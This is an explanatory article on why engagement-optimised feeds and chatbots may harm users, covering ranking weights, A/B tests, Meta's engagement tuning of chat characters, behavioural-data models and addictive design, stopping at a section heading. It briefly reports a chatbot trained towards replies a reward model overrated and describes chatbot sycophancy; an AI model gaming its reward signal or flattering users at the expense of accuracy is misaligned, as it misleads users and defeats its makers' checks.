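# Causes of harm from engagement-optimised recommender and chatbot systems

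## How engagement tuning works and what is in dispute

A recommender system is a program that chooses the few items a particular person will see from far more than anyone could look at. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, and suggest songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. Most large social platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how likely each user is to engage with them. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, session length or return visits. Some companies now tune chatbots for engagement too.

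Critics blame engagement-optimised recommenders and chatbots for use that people cannot control, and for distorting what people want. The evidence of harm is uneven. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey co-written by staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, described the findings on teenagers' well-being as mixed. Where harm does occur, people disagree about why, and much of that disagreement depends on details of how the systems work.

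### How a feed ranks posts

A platform company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who keep coming back, but neither goal is much help to a program ranking posts for a particular user. Engagement is more useful because the program can immediately measure whether the user interacted with each post it showed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this explanation in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal.

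X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes the ranking steps easy to follow. Other large platforms work in much the same way.

1. The system gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.
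2. A machine-learning model predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost, click, mute the author or report the post. Feeds built around video also predict watch time.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from crowding out the rest, it shows the posts with the highest scores.
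5. It logs what the user does.
6. Engineers retrain the model on the log.

Written as a formula, the score of post *p* for user *u* is

score(*u*, *p*) = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *p*)

where *a* runs over the possible actions, P is the predicted probability of each, and *w* is its weight.

Recommender systems use records of what users did, called behavioural data, to predict how a user will respond to a post, based on how people who behave similarly responded to similar posts. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Predictions for individual users are still poor. In 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are better at finding what will hold the attention of a large number of people or a particular niche.

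The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a feed is ranking two posts for a user named Maya: a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's claim that nobody should tip waiters. The numbers in this example are invented, and a like always has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
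| Tipping post | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Raising the reply weight from 2 to 5 moves the tipping post ahead of the photo into first place, with the order flipping at 3.2. The model's predictions about Maya are the same in both columns, so the order changes only because someone edited the weight.

In 2018 Facebook began scoring posts by "meaningful social interactions", hoping to show people more from friends and family, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, but the weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that this continued to favour divisive posts, though confirming or ruling this out would require further internal documents.

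Weights can also be negative. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 X's published weights were 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that the report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Some people had divided the weights and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. With X's weights, Maya's photo scores 0.15 and the tipping post 0.32. But if the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that Maya will report the tipping post, that post loses 0.234 and drops below the photo.

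If Maya replies to the tipping post, even to say how wrong it is, the system logs the reply as a success. X's model takes a user's past actions as an input, so Maya's later feeds may lean towards similar posts even before the model is retrained. Retraining can then spread the pattern to people who behave as Maya does. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's output shapes behaviour that then becomes its training data. The log is also skewed because people pay more attention to posts near the top of the feed, so some of what looks like interest is an effect of the previous ranking.

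### How companies test a change

Before releasing a new weight or button to everyone, a company usually runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to two groups, gives only one group the change, and compares, for example, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

Most A/B tests are too short to measure long-term effects, because a company that makes countless changes a year can't wait six months for the result of each. Narayanan cites an exception, in which Facebook ran a long test of notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A one-week test would have led the company to choose the wrong version even by its own measure. The tests also can't detect harms to society at large. If a feed damages public debate, it does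 so for both groups, so comparing them shows no difference.

### How companies tune a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model fluency and knowledge but little information about which replies people like. Training on human feedback then adjusts the model towards replies that raters or users score highly.

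Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, set out how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw two possible replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. From these choices Meta trained a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a number *r*. Training adjusts the numbers so that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B comes close to

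1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean that people should prefer each reply half the time, and a lead of 2 means that they should prefer A about 88% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of replies in place of the annotators. The chatbot writes several replies to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and Meta trains the chatbot on the best. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot further towards high-scoring replies by having it practise and strengthening whatever scores well. Meta also used live behaviour, training models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and using those predictions to help select training examples.

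Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests on live users, typically with a tenth of traffic in each group. It tracked "breadth", roughly how regularly people engaged during the week, and "depth", the total engagement of those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both, with the best raising breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

On live users' messages, the reward model rated replies from the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This guards against a reward model that mispredicts engagement, but does not address the gap between engagement and what users would want on reflection,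 which neither breadth nor depth measures.

Meta built these characters for social chat and says it optimised them for engagement, so the case is poor evidence of how companies tune general assistants. Nie and colleagues contrast the characters with assistants, which they describe as products meant to be knowledgeable and truthful. But companies also rely on ratings to tune assistants, and ratings are one suspected source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

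A company can also tune a chatbot without retraining it, by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *SAGE* (2026) describes this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. An automated method proposes new instructions, clinicians review them, and A/B tests compare them on users. Slingshot rules out versions that do worse on its safety and sycophancy checks, then judges the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. *SAGE* defends this measure as practical, because the software logs return visits automatically, while symptom questionnaires burden users, many of whom stop answering. It adds that people who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. This supports the measure less than it may seem to, since people who are getting better for other reasons may be more inclined to return.

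### What people decide and what the system learns

X's ranking model learns from users' behaviour that some posts, such as arguments about tipping, draw replies. Nobody at X writes a rule that ranks them above holiday photos. X says it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from its ranking system and relies on the model instead. People still choose the objective and set the weights, and they change them often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user called Mick, reports that the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 between August and early December 2026. People also build the design features around the feed, such as autoplay and notifications, and decide whether to launch a version after seeing test results. For chatbots, people write the question that annotators answer, and asking which reply is "more engaging" will produce a different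 chatbot from asking which is more accurate.

How much control this gives engineers is also in dispute. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems, because they prefer to stay neutral between kinds of content and trust the algorithm to find what users want. That fits Facebook's trouble with reshares. But a few controls can still have large effects. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He also said that raising the weight of replies to friends' posts had sharply reduced it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* relayed his comments, but its reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed.

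### Compulsive use and distorted preferences

Compulsive use is use that a person wants to cut down but fails to. The term is broader than clinical addiction and doesn't depend on hours of use. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled an app five times this year probably qualifies, even at forty minutes a day, while someone who happily watches chess videos for four hours a night does not. The time spent recorded in an engagement log can't be used to distinguish these two people, and it would make the chess viewer look like the more serious case.

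The distortion of what people want covers two things. One is misread preference, where the system infers a person's wants wrongly but doesn't change them. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. This can differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar gap on X. Researchers surveyed 715 users about their values and compared the answers with the users' feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the "For You" feed than posts that matched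 them. People reply to what angers them, and the system treats those replies as a sign that they want more. A conflict with users' values doesn't prove that the system misread their wants, since some people do want to read their opponents.

The other is induced preference change, in which the system changes what a person wants. Suppose that after a year of seeing arguments about tipping, Maya has come to enjoy them, and says so when asked. The system's estimate of what she wants is now correct, but the system helped to create that want. Such change can be harmless or welcome, as when a music service gives someone a taste for jazz. To detect it, researchers have to ask the same people what they want at different times and compare them with similar people who had a different feed, so a snapshot like the one from X is not enough.

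The remedies also differ. Asking Maya what she wants and ranking by her answer corrects a misreading, but it doesn't help once her wants have changed, because her answer will reflect the change. Similarly, if a product changes Maya so much that she no longer wishes to cut down, her use is by definition no longer compulsive, but it's hard to see that as an improvement.

### Purpose, knowledge and negligence

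People often say that companies cause compulsive use "deliberately", which can mean several things. A company that adds autoplay to a video app acts with purpose if it does so to keep people watching when they are trying to stop. It acts with knowledge if it wants only more watch time, learns from its own research that autoplay has this effect, and keeps using it. It is negligent if it never checks for this effect when a reasonably careful company would have.

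It is fair to call harm "deliberate" when a company intended it, and many people would also use the word when the company knew about the harm. Critics often wrongly apply it to negligence as well, but a company that failed to check for a result did not choose it. Aiming for engagement is also different from aiming for harm. A memo that sets a watch-time target proves that the company wanted more watch time, but it takes further evidence to show what the company knew or intended about people who wanted to watch less.

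### The four views

One explanation for the harm is that the systems learn from clicks and pauses that misrepresent what people want, and so cater to impulse over reflection. A second is that companies design products to keep people using them past the point where they would choose to stop, because use brings in money. A third is that optimising hard for any proxy eventually makes it diverge from what it was meant to measure, whatever anyone intends. A fourth is that users' own circumstances, such as loneliness, distress or an empty evening, cause most of the harm, and that much the same harm would occur with a different product.

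All four views can be true together. Maya might be out of work and sleeping badly. She might reply in anger to posts, and the system might count her replies as signs that she likes the posts and show her more like them with each retraining. The app's makers might have seen late-night use rise in a test and launched anyway. The views conflict only when someone attributes most of the harm to one cause or denies that another matters. Settling that means asking whether Maya would still have been up at two in the morning if one thing had been different, such as the system's weights, the autoplay feature, or her lack of a job.

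## The view that systems mistake behaviour for preference

On this view, much of the harm comes from mistaking what people do for what they want, and even a company with the best intentions would make that mistake. Suppose a company carried no advertising and wanted only for its users to be glad of the time they spent on its feed. It would still have to work out what they like, with little to go on except a log of their behaviour. If a user scrolled until two in the morning, the log would show a long session full of clicks and replies, and she would look like a happy customer even if she regretted staying up.

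*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the mistake with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest absent-mindedly empties it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but with chips the guest may be delighted or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. A host who knows only that the bowl is empty can't tell which, so even a kind host can make things worse by refilling it.

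Recommender systems can cope with plenty of human error as long as it is random. One person taps a post by accident, another overlooks a post they would have liked, and over millions of users such slips cancel out. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's error as the gap between the choice they make and the one they would make after careful thought, with all the information they could have had at the time. The paper points out that recommenders rely on the implicit assumption that this gap averages zero after accounting for the features of the person and the choice. If people's errors instead consistently favour whatever is hardest to stop looking at, more data only increases the system's statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

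### A model of a user who stays too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan turn the party into a mathematical model by splitting the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive side reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective side thinks ahead, and the model counts its interests as the user's real interests. The user views items one after another, and four quantities govern what happens:

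- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still has some use for more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while that interest lasts. Afterwards, items are worth nothing to it.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- *p* is the probability that an item grabs the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

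A session has two stretches. While the reflective side is interested, impulse makes no difference, because the user would have carried on anyway. This stretch lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then the interest runs out, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grab them. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the stretches together gives

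expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app. If the second expression is negative, the user stays away, and both length and utility are zero.

Take *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and let the company make its content steadily more moreish.

| *p* | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
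|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the user has a use for ten items on average, and the rest are overrun. If a company raised *p* slightly in each of a series of A/B tests, sessions would lengthen each time until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, sessions are always longest at the value of *p* that leaves the user with no net benefit. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

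The company can't see this coming from session data. Suppose the average session grows from 10 items to 14 in a test. The cause may be that *p* rose from 0 to 0.8, which would lower utility from 5 to 1. Or the content may now hold the user's considered interest for longer, with *p* still at 0 and *q* up from 0.9 to about 0.93, which would raise utility to 7. The spread of session lengths doesn't help either, because it stays the same if *p* and *q* swap values. With items worth *v* = 3, a session's utility is 16 when *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, but 1 when the values are swapped.

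Gripping content is not bad in itself, and a video that is hard to turn off is often a better video. If value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, the user does best at a *p* of about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items and a utility of 9.7. Up to that point, pursuing engagement serves the user well. But a company that maximises session length will keep raising *p* to about 0.93, where sessions run to 24 items and utility is back to zero. Engagement can also be misleading when impulse plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have done the job. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users close to the best they could get. Someone who happily watches chess for four hours a night may well value what they watch.

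A company can also track how often users visit. Since the reflective side decides whether to visit, longer sessions combined with fewer visits are a sign of trouble, and Meta could in principle detect this using its separate measures of breadth and depth for its AI characters. But visits are an imperfect guide. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a post a friend shares in another app can start a session before the reflective side has decided anything, and a notification might have a similar effect.

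The model assumes that users know how much they get from the app and stop using it once it is no longer worthwhile, so nobody in it is worse off on average for using the app. It can explain why Maya stays until two when she meant to stop at midnight, but not why someone whom the app harms overall returns every day, unless that person misjudges what the app does to them. Users in the model also never change, which rules out both habit and induced preference change, although Kleinberg and colleagues accept that habit may play a major part in overuse. Finally, the model assumes that the reflective side is right, but someone who resolves to read only long articles about trade policy and then enjoys half an hour of cat videos may have been wrong about which was the better way to spend the evening.

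### What behavioural data leave out

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that the same difficulty arises almost wherever machines learn from people. They call something an inversion problem when the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record and that must be inferred from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires physics, because temperature, pressure and salinity all affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, inferring what people want from their clicks requires a theory of how wants lead to clicks. The same difficulty arises in interpreting a chatbot rater's choice of the more agreeable of two replies.

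Their main example is a fictional "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags disappear quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. The manufacturer earns nothing from these orders. It makes its money by selling pantries, and depends on customers liking them enough to buy another. The owner therefore overeats although nobody profits from it, which separates the effect of mistaking behaviour for preference from the effect of a profit motive. The two are hard to separate at any real social media company.

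The same behaviour can have many explanations. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists six for a user who skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. These include that the user enjoyed the second video, that it caught their eye although they think such videos a waste of time, that they watched it out of loathing, and that they didn't watch it at all because their spouse was talking to them. A system that has only the twelve seconds doesn't have enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

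People seem to know things about their own tastes that records of their behaviour lack. They might know, for instance, that they disliked a film's trailer. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that had asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the eventual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger ones that the researchers trained.

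Members' advantage over the trained recommenders shrinks in ranking, the task that matters most to a feed. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's guesses had ranked them correctly 72% of the time and the recommenders 64% to 67%, a gap that could be due to chance. These recommenders also learned from ratings, which people give on purpose. So Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that the records are incomplete, but they don't show whether clicks and watch time err in a harmful direction.

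### Learning from snap decisions

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of error in *Automating Automaticity*, using prejudice as their case. People tend to favour their own group more in snap decisions than in considered ones, so a system that learns from snap decisions can be expected to favour users' own groups more than the users would want.

In the first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a review and the name of the person recommending it. The researchers chose names that signal race and gender and assigned them at random, so the quality of the films couldn't explain a preference for some names over others. Some participants had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes, were warned that this wasn't much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

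Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. Both groups chose somewhat under a fifth of the films on offer from other groups, so the effect of rushing is modest but not trivial. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on unrushed choices placed own-group recommendations about one slot higher than the rest, while the one trained on rushed choices placed them 2.7 slots higher.

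A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points when unrushed and 0.5 when rushed, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms favoured the men's own group by 1.9 slots when trained on the unrushed choices and 3.3 when trained on the rushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over everything it can't observe about a film, which removes noise and lets a slight group difference decide the order. It also pools data across posts and users, so one user's bias against some posts can lower the ranking of similar posts for everyone. This process can magnify a small bias, but it would magnify a chance difference just as much, so the second experiment adds little to the evidence that rushing makes bias worse.

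Agan and colleagues then compared two rankings on Facebook. News Feed orders friends' posts and learns largely from quick reactions. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about these suggestions than about News Feed posts on all nine measures. In the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom and rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 items. Users wanted to see posts by friends of other races about as much as posts by friends of their own race. But among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those by own-race friends 1.19 slots higher. In India, where the audit covered 200 users and compared Hindus with Muslims, the difference was 1.11 slots.

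For People You May Know, they detected no bias in either country. The American data, from 436 users, rule out a difference of more than about 0.19 slots. The Indian sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.84 slots.

Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the Facebook comparison doesn't cleanly isolate snap behaviour as the cause, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and outsiders can't see how either works. The ratings also differed. Users rated News Feed posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated People You May Know suggestions by how familiar the person was, and people don't want to befriend everyone they recognise. The first film experiment is therefore the better evidence for the mechanism, and the audits make it plausible that something similar happens at Facebook's scale. Both the experiment and the audits concern group bias, and neither measured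 whether anyone stayed on longer than they wanted to.

The problem may extend further. *The Inversion Problem* notes that the most automatic behaviours are also likely to be the most plentiful in the data, since people do quick things more often than slow ones. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) restates the argument and adds that the fast reactions that dominate the data are often emotional. But haste can't fully explain the problem, because the angry replies that help ragebait spread on X take more thought than pausing on a video. Maya, for example, may have written her rebuttal to the tipping post with great care.

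### When obsession looks like enthusiasm

The users whose behaviour is the least reliable guide to their preferences may also be the most at risk of harm. *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University who began to think about this problem after having an eating disorder. She describes opening Instagram for entertainment and getting one video after another about exercise and healthy cooking. Someone with an obsession may engage with it more intensely than a contented user engages with anything, so the system treats the obsession as an unusually strong preference. It shows more of the same, the user becomes more absorbed, and the next round of data indicates an even stronger preference. Firullo calls this a cursed equilibrium, a term she borrows from game theory.

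Firullo is concerned about an unbroken run of posts that are each harmless, such as smoothie recipes or stomach exercises, so removing harmful posts would not solve the problem. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) notes that a system can show someone ever more specific taco recipes without doing any damage, but doing the same with depressing content for a depressed user may deepen the illness while engagement goes up. Firullo also describes a simpler case, in which a person with cancer goes online hoping for cat videos and gets advertisements for cancer treatment because of their earlier searches.

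The cancer patient is a clear example of misread preference. The eating disorder is more complicated because the feed first misreads what Firullo wanted and then, if she is right, strengthens the obsession that produced the misleading data. By that stage the person is changing too, and correcting the original mistake might come too late. Her account is a hypothesis based on personal experience, and it doesn't measure how often such spirals occur or how much the feed adds to an existing illness. Other users' testimony has the same limits. The 21 people with diagnosed mental illness in the workshops for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* had their own theories of how feeds treated them, but they couldn't see the ranking, and such theories are often wrong.

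### How a ranking distorts its own data

A user who never acted on a regrettable impulse would still leave a misleading log, because the system's ranking affects which posts the user notices. If 80% of people notice the post at the top of a page, 20% notice the one in tenth place, and one in ten of those who notice either post clicks on it, then out of a thousand visitors, 80 will click on the top post and 20 on the other. A system that only counts clicks will rate the top post four times as appealing and keep it there, although people who notice the two posts like them equally.

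This is position bias, and search engines have dealt with it fairly well. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how attention falls off down a page of results, and engineers built ranking algorithms that correct for it. In the example, dividing clicks by the number of people who noticed each post gives 10% for both. *The Inversion Problem* cites this as proof that inferring even part of a user's mental state can be worthwhile. But the corrected figure is still a click rate, so the chips and the salad would score the same if people reached for both equally often.

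Position can also compound the effect of snap decisions. Among the ten posts that Facebook users in Agan and colleagues' audit most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own racial group. The share was 50.5% among the first ten posts that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% among the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", since the ranking makes other groups' posts harder to find and users then pass over more of the ones they do find. A system that retrains on those reactions learns from the set with the 59.9% own-group share. That figure comes from only 104 people, but a further lab experiment had a consistent result. Participants chose more own-group recommendations from a list ranked by an algorithm trained on rushed choices than from a shuffled list.

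Exposure also distorts the data. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, which are the ones they expected to like, so the ratings provide little information about the films they passed over. Chen and colleagues note from earlier research that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it, so a system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own predictions.

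Some tastes take repeated exposure to acquire. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* quotes a researcher named Knight on hip-hop, which at first sounded abrasive to many listeners raised on rock. Knight argues that if Spotify had been as dominant in the 1980s as it is now, their early dislike would have pushed the genre far down the recommendations. Nobody can test that, and radio and record shops also had reasons to avoid what customers disliked. The example also fits poorly with the view that systems misread preferences, because the listeners did dislike hip-hop at first. The system would have identified their dislike correctly, but acting on it would have kept them from discovering that they could come to love the genre.

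### Whether trusting behaviour is a design choice

Companies choose to learn from clicks, and everyone involved can see that engagement brings in money. Brown says that recommenders set users at odds with their own considered wishes "by design", because they rely on signals from which nobody could infer those wishes. Firullo doesn't think the harm is deliberate, but she accuses platforms of a "lack of responsibility" for neglecting what engagement can hide. If Brown and Firullo are right, blaming the data obscures the responsibility of the people who chose to rely on it. When the goal is simply to maximise engagement, a system that does so is doing what its owners want, and *The Inversion Problem* concedes that there is then "no problem" of inversion.

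Defenders of this view reply that a company with different motives would have much the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an altruistic outsider who writes a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plug-in could learn only from the user's activity, it would also promote whatever was most engaging. A company can ask people directly, as researchers did in an audit of Twitter's feed, but few people answer. MovieLens showed its question on the homepage 3.0 million times and got no answer 98.8% of the time. A company might rely on clicks simply because it has billions of them.

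That is a good answer to the charge that companies rely on behavioural data to cause harm, but a weaker answer to the charge of negligence. Ranking every post by what users say they want takes a huge number of survey responses, but checking whether longer sessions leave people more or less satisfied takes only a modest survey, and many platforms already run surveys. The excuse also no longer applies once a company has checked and found that they leave people less satisfied.

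Kleinberg and colleagues have a further response to people who mostly blame profit. Even if profit is the main cause, regulators will need some account of how impulse and judgement interact before they can say which practices to restrict, since many profitable products keep people's attention by being good. The model covers design features as well as content. Autoplay, for example, raises *p* without changing the videos, because it gives the viewer's reflective side fewer chances to step in. A company might add autoplay because it sincerely believes that longer viewing means happier viewers. If that belief were the only problem, evidence that viewers regretted the extra hours would be enough to make the company switch autoplay off.

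## The view that companies design for compulsive use

Critics of the industry think a company funded by advertising would leave autoplay on even if it knew viewers regretted the extra hours, because those hours bring in money. On this view, compulsive use results from commercial design, and giving companies better information about what users want would not end it.

In a 2023 complaint against Meta, 33 US states accused the company of using technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare youth and teens", and wrote, "Its motive is profit" (Ortutay, Associated Press). Meta replied that the states had relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", CBS News reported. The case is now heading for a settlement, which the California Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), repeating the central allegation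 that Meta's features "drive compulsive use by children and teens".

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in May 2026 that online harms to children "result from design choices and business practices that undermine safety". In his statement in OHCHR's *Child Safety Online Guidelines* (2026), he names infinite scroll, autoplay and persistent notifications. In *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC compares platforms to cars whose airbags fail. *ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Vienna research institute, calls addictive behaviour "a strategic feature for economic interests".

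These critics agree about the cause but differ on whether companies acted purposely, knowingly or negligently. Wiesböck and colleagues allege purpose, though they cite other scholars' writing about the industry as evidence of motive. EPIC alleges knowledge. Türk's own words could fit any of the three, and the phrase "deliberate commercial choices" comes from a paraphrase in UN News' *Banning children from social media is not the answer, UN warns* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses Meta of failing to assess the risks of its design adequately, which is closer to negligence.

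### Removing the stopping point

A newspaper has a last page, and the end of a television episode gives the viewer a chance to stop. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, and autoplay starts the next video unless someone intervenes, so users can continue without deciding to. States suing TikTok argue that endless scrolling "strips away a natural stopping point", according to ConsumerAffairs' *States sue TikTok saying it exploits and harms young users*. The Minnesota Attorney General (2023) quotes Aza Raskin, who developed infinite scroll, as saying that people whose brains get no time to catch up with their impulses "just keep scrolling".

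Experimental psychology supports the general idea. People tend to stay with whatever happens by default, and weighing tomorrow's tiredness against tonight's next video takes time and mental effort. There is less evidence on the specific design features. A 2023 review by Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, found mostly interviews and focus groups. Binge-watchers in the focus groups generally named autoplay as the biggest challenge to their self-control. This is good evidence of how autoplay feels, but not of how much less they would have watched without it.

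People also often lose track of time when they enjoy a novel. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) treats such absorption as a problem only when it reduces people's sense of control, and cites research in which nudging people who scrolled too quickly made them feel more in control. *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long study of 104 people, found that how well its pop-ups and its visual and vibrating interruptions worked depended partly on users' impulsivity and self-control.

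### Unpredictable rewards

The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals press a lever at a high, steady rate when food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. Slot machines work similarly. Each play has the same chance of winning whatever came before, so a losing run is no reason to think that the next play is less likely to win. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* is one of many works that apply the comparison to feeds. If each video has a one-in-five chance of delighting Maya, there is about an 11% chance that ten in a row won't, and the eleventh is still as likely to delight her as the first.

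Laboratory research supports the claim about unpredictable rewards. Flayelle and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards that stayed unpredictable, however much experience the subject gained, led to persistent behaviour resembling addiction. Research on gambling devices supports the same conclusion. Applying it to feeds relies mostly on analogy, since Flayelle and colleagues knew of no formal analysis of these reward schedules outside gambling. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a theoretical paper from 2026, adds that no direct evidence establishes that recommenders use the kind of reward schedule found in slot machines.

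The unpredictability of feeds may not be deliberate. A slot machine pays out at random, whereas X's ranking puts the highest-scoring posts first. A feed still disappoints because predictions about individual users are poor. The slot-machine theory implies that a recommender that always predicted correctly would be less gripping than today's, which few critics expect. However, some designers have deliberately borrowed from Skinner's tradition. *Citizens Versus the Internet* reports that Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that this tradition inspired the app's algorithms.

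### Notifications

Unlike infinite scroll, which can only prolong a session, a notification can start one. Psychologists distinguish acting for a goal from acting out of habit. A cue triggers a habit, and the habit can persist after its result has lost its value, so a well-trained rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A buzzing phone could become such a cue. Flayelle and colleagues cite research in which notifications prompted more sessions among people with problematic smartphone use.

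They also suggest that personalised alerts might trigger craving, as the sight of a casino can in a gambler. The evidence for this outside gambling is inconclusive, partly because researchers have relied on questionnaires about "urges", a word that may mean different things for shopping and for video games. Posts that expire give users another reason to respond at once. In interviews, people said they kept checking Instagram "stories", which disappear after a set time, because they feared missing something.

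Notifications are hard to judge as a class, because Maya's phone buzzes the same way whether her sister has written to her or a stranger has posted a video. She probably wants the first alert, and the second may get her to open the app only because it sounds like the first.

### Like counts and streaks

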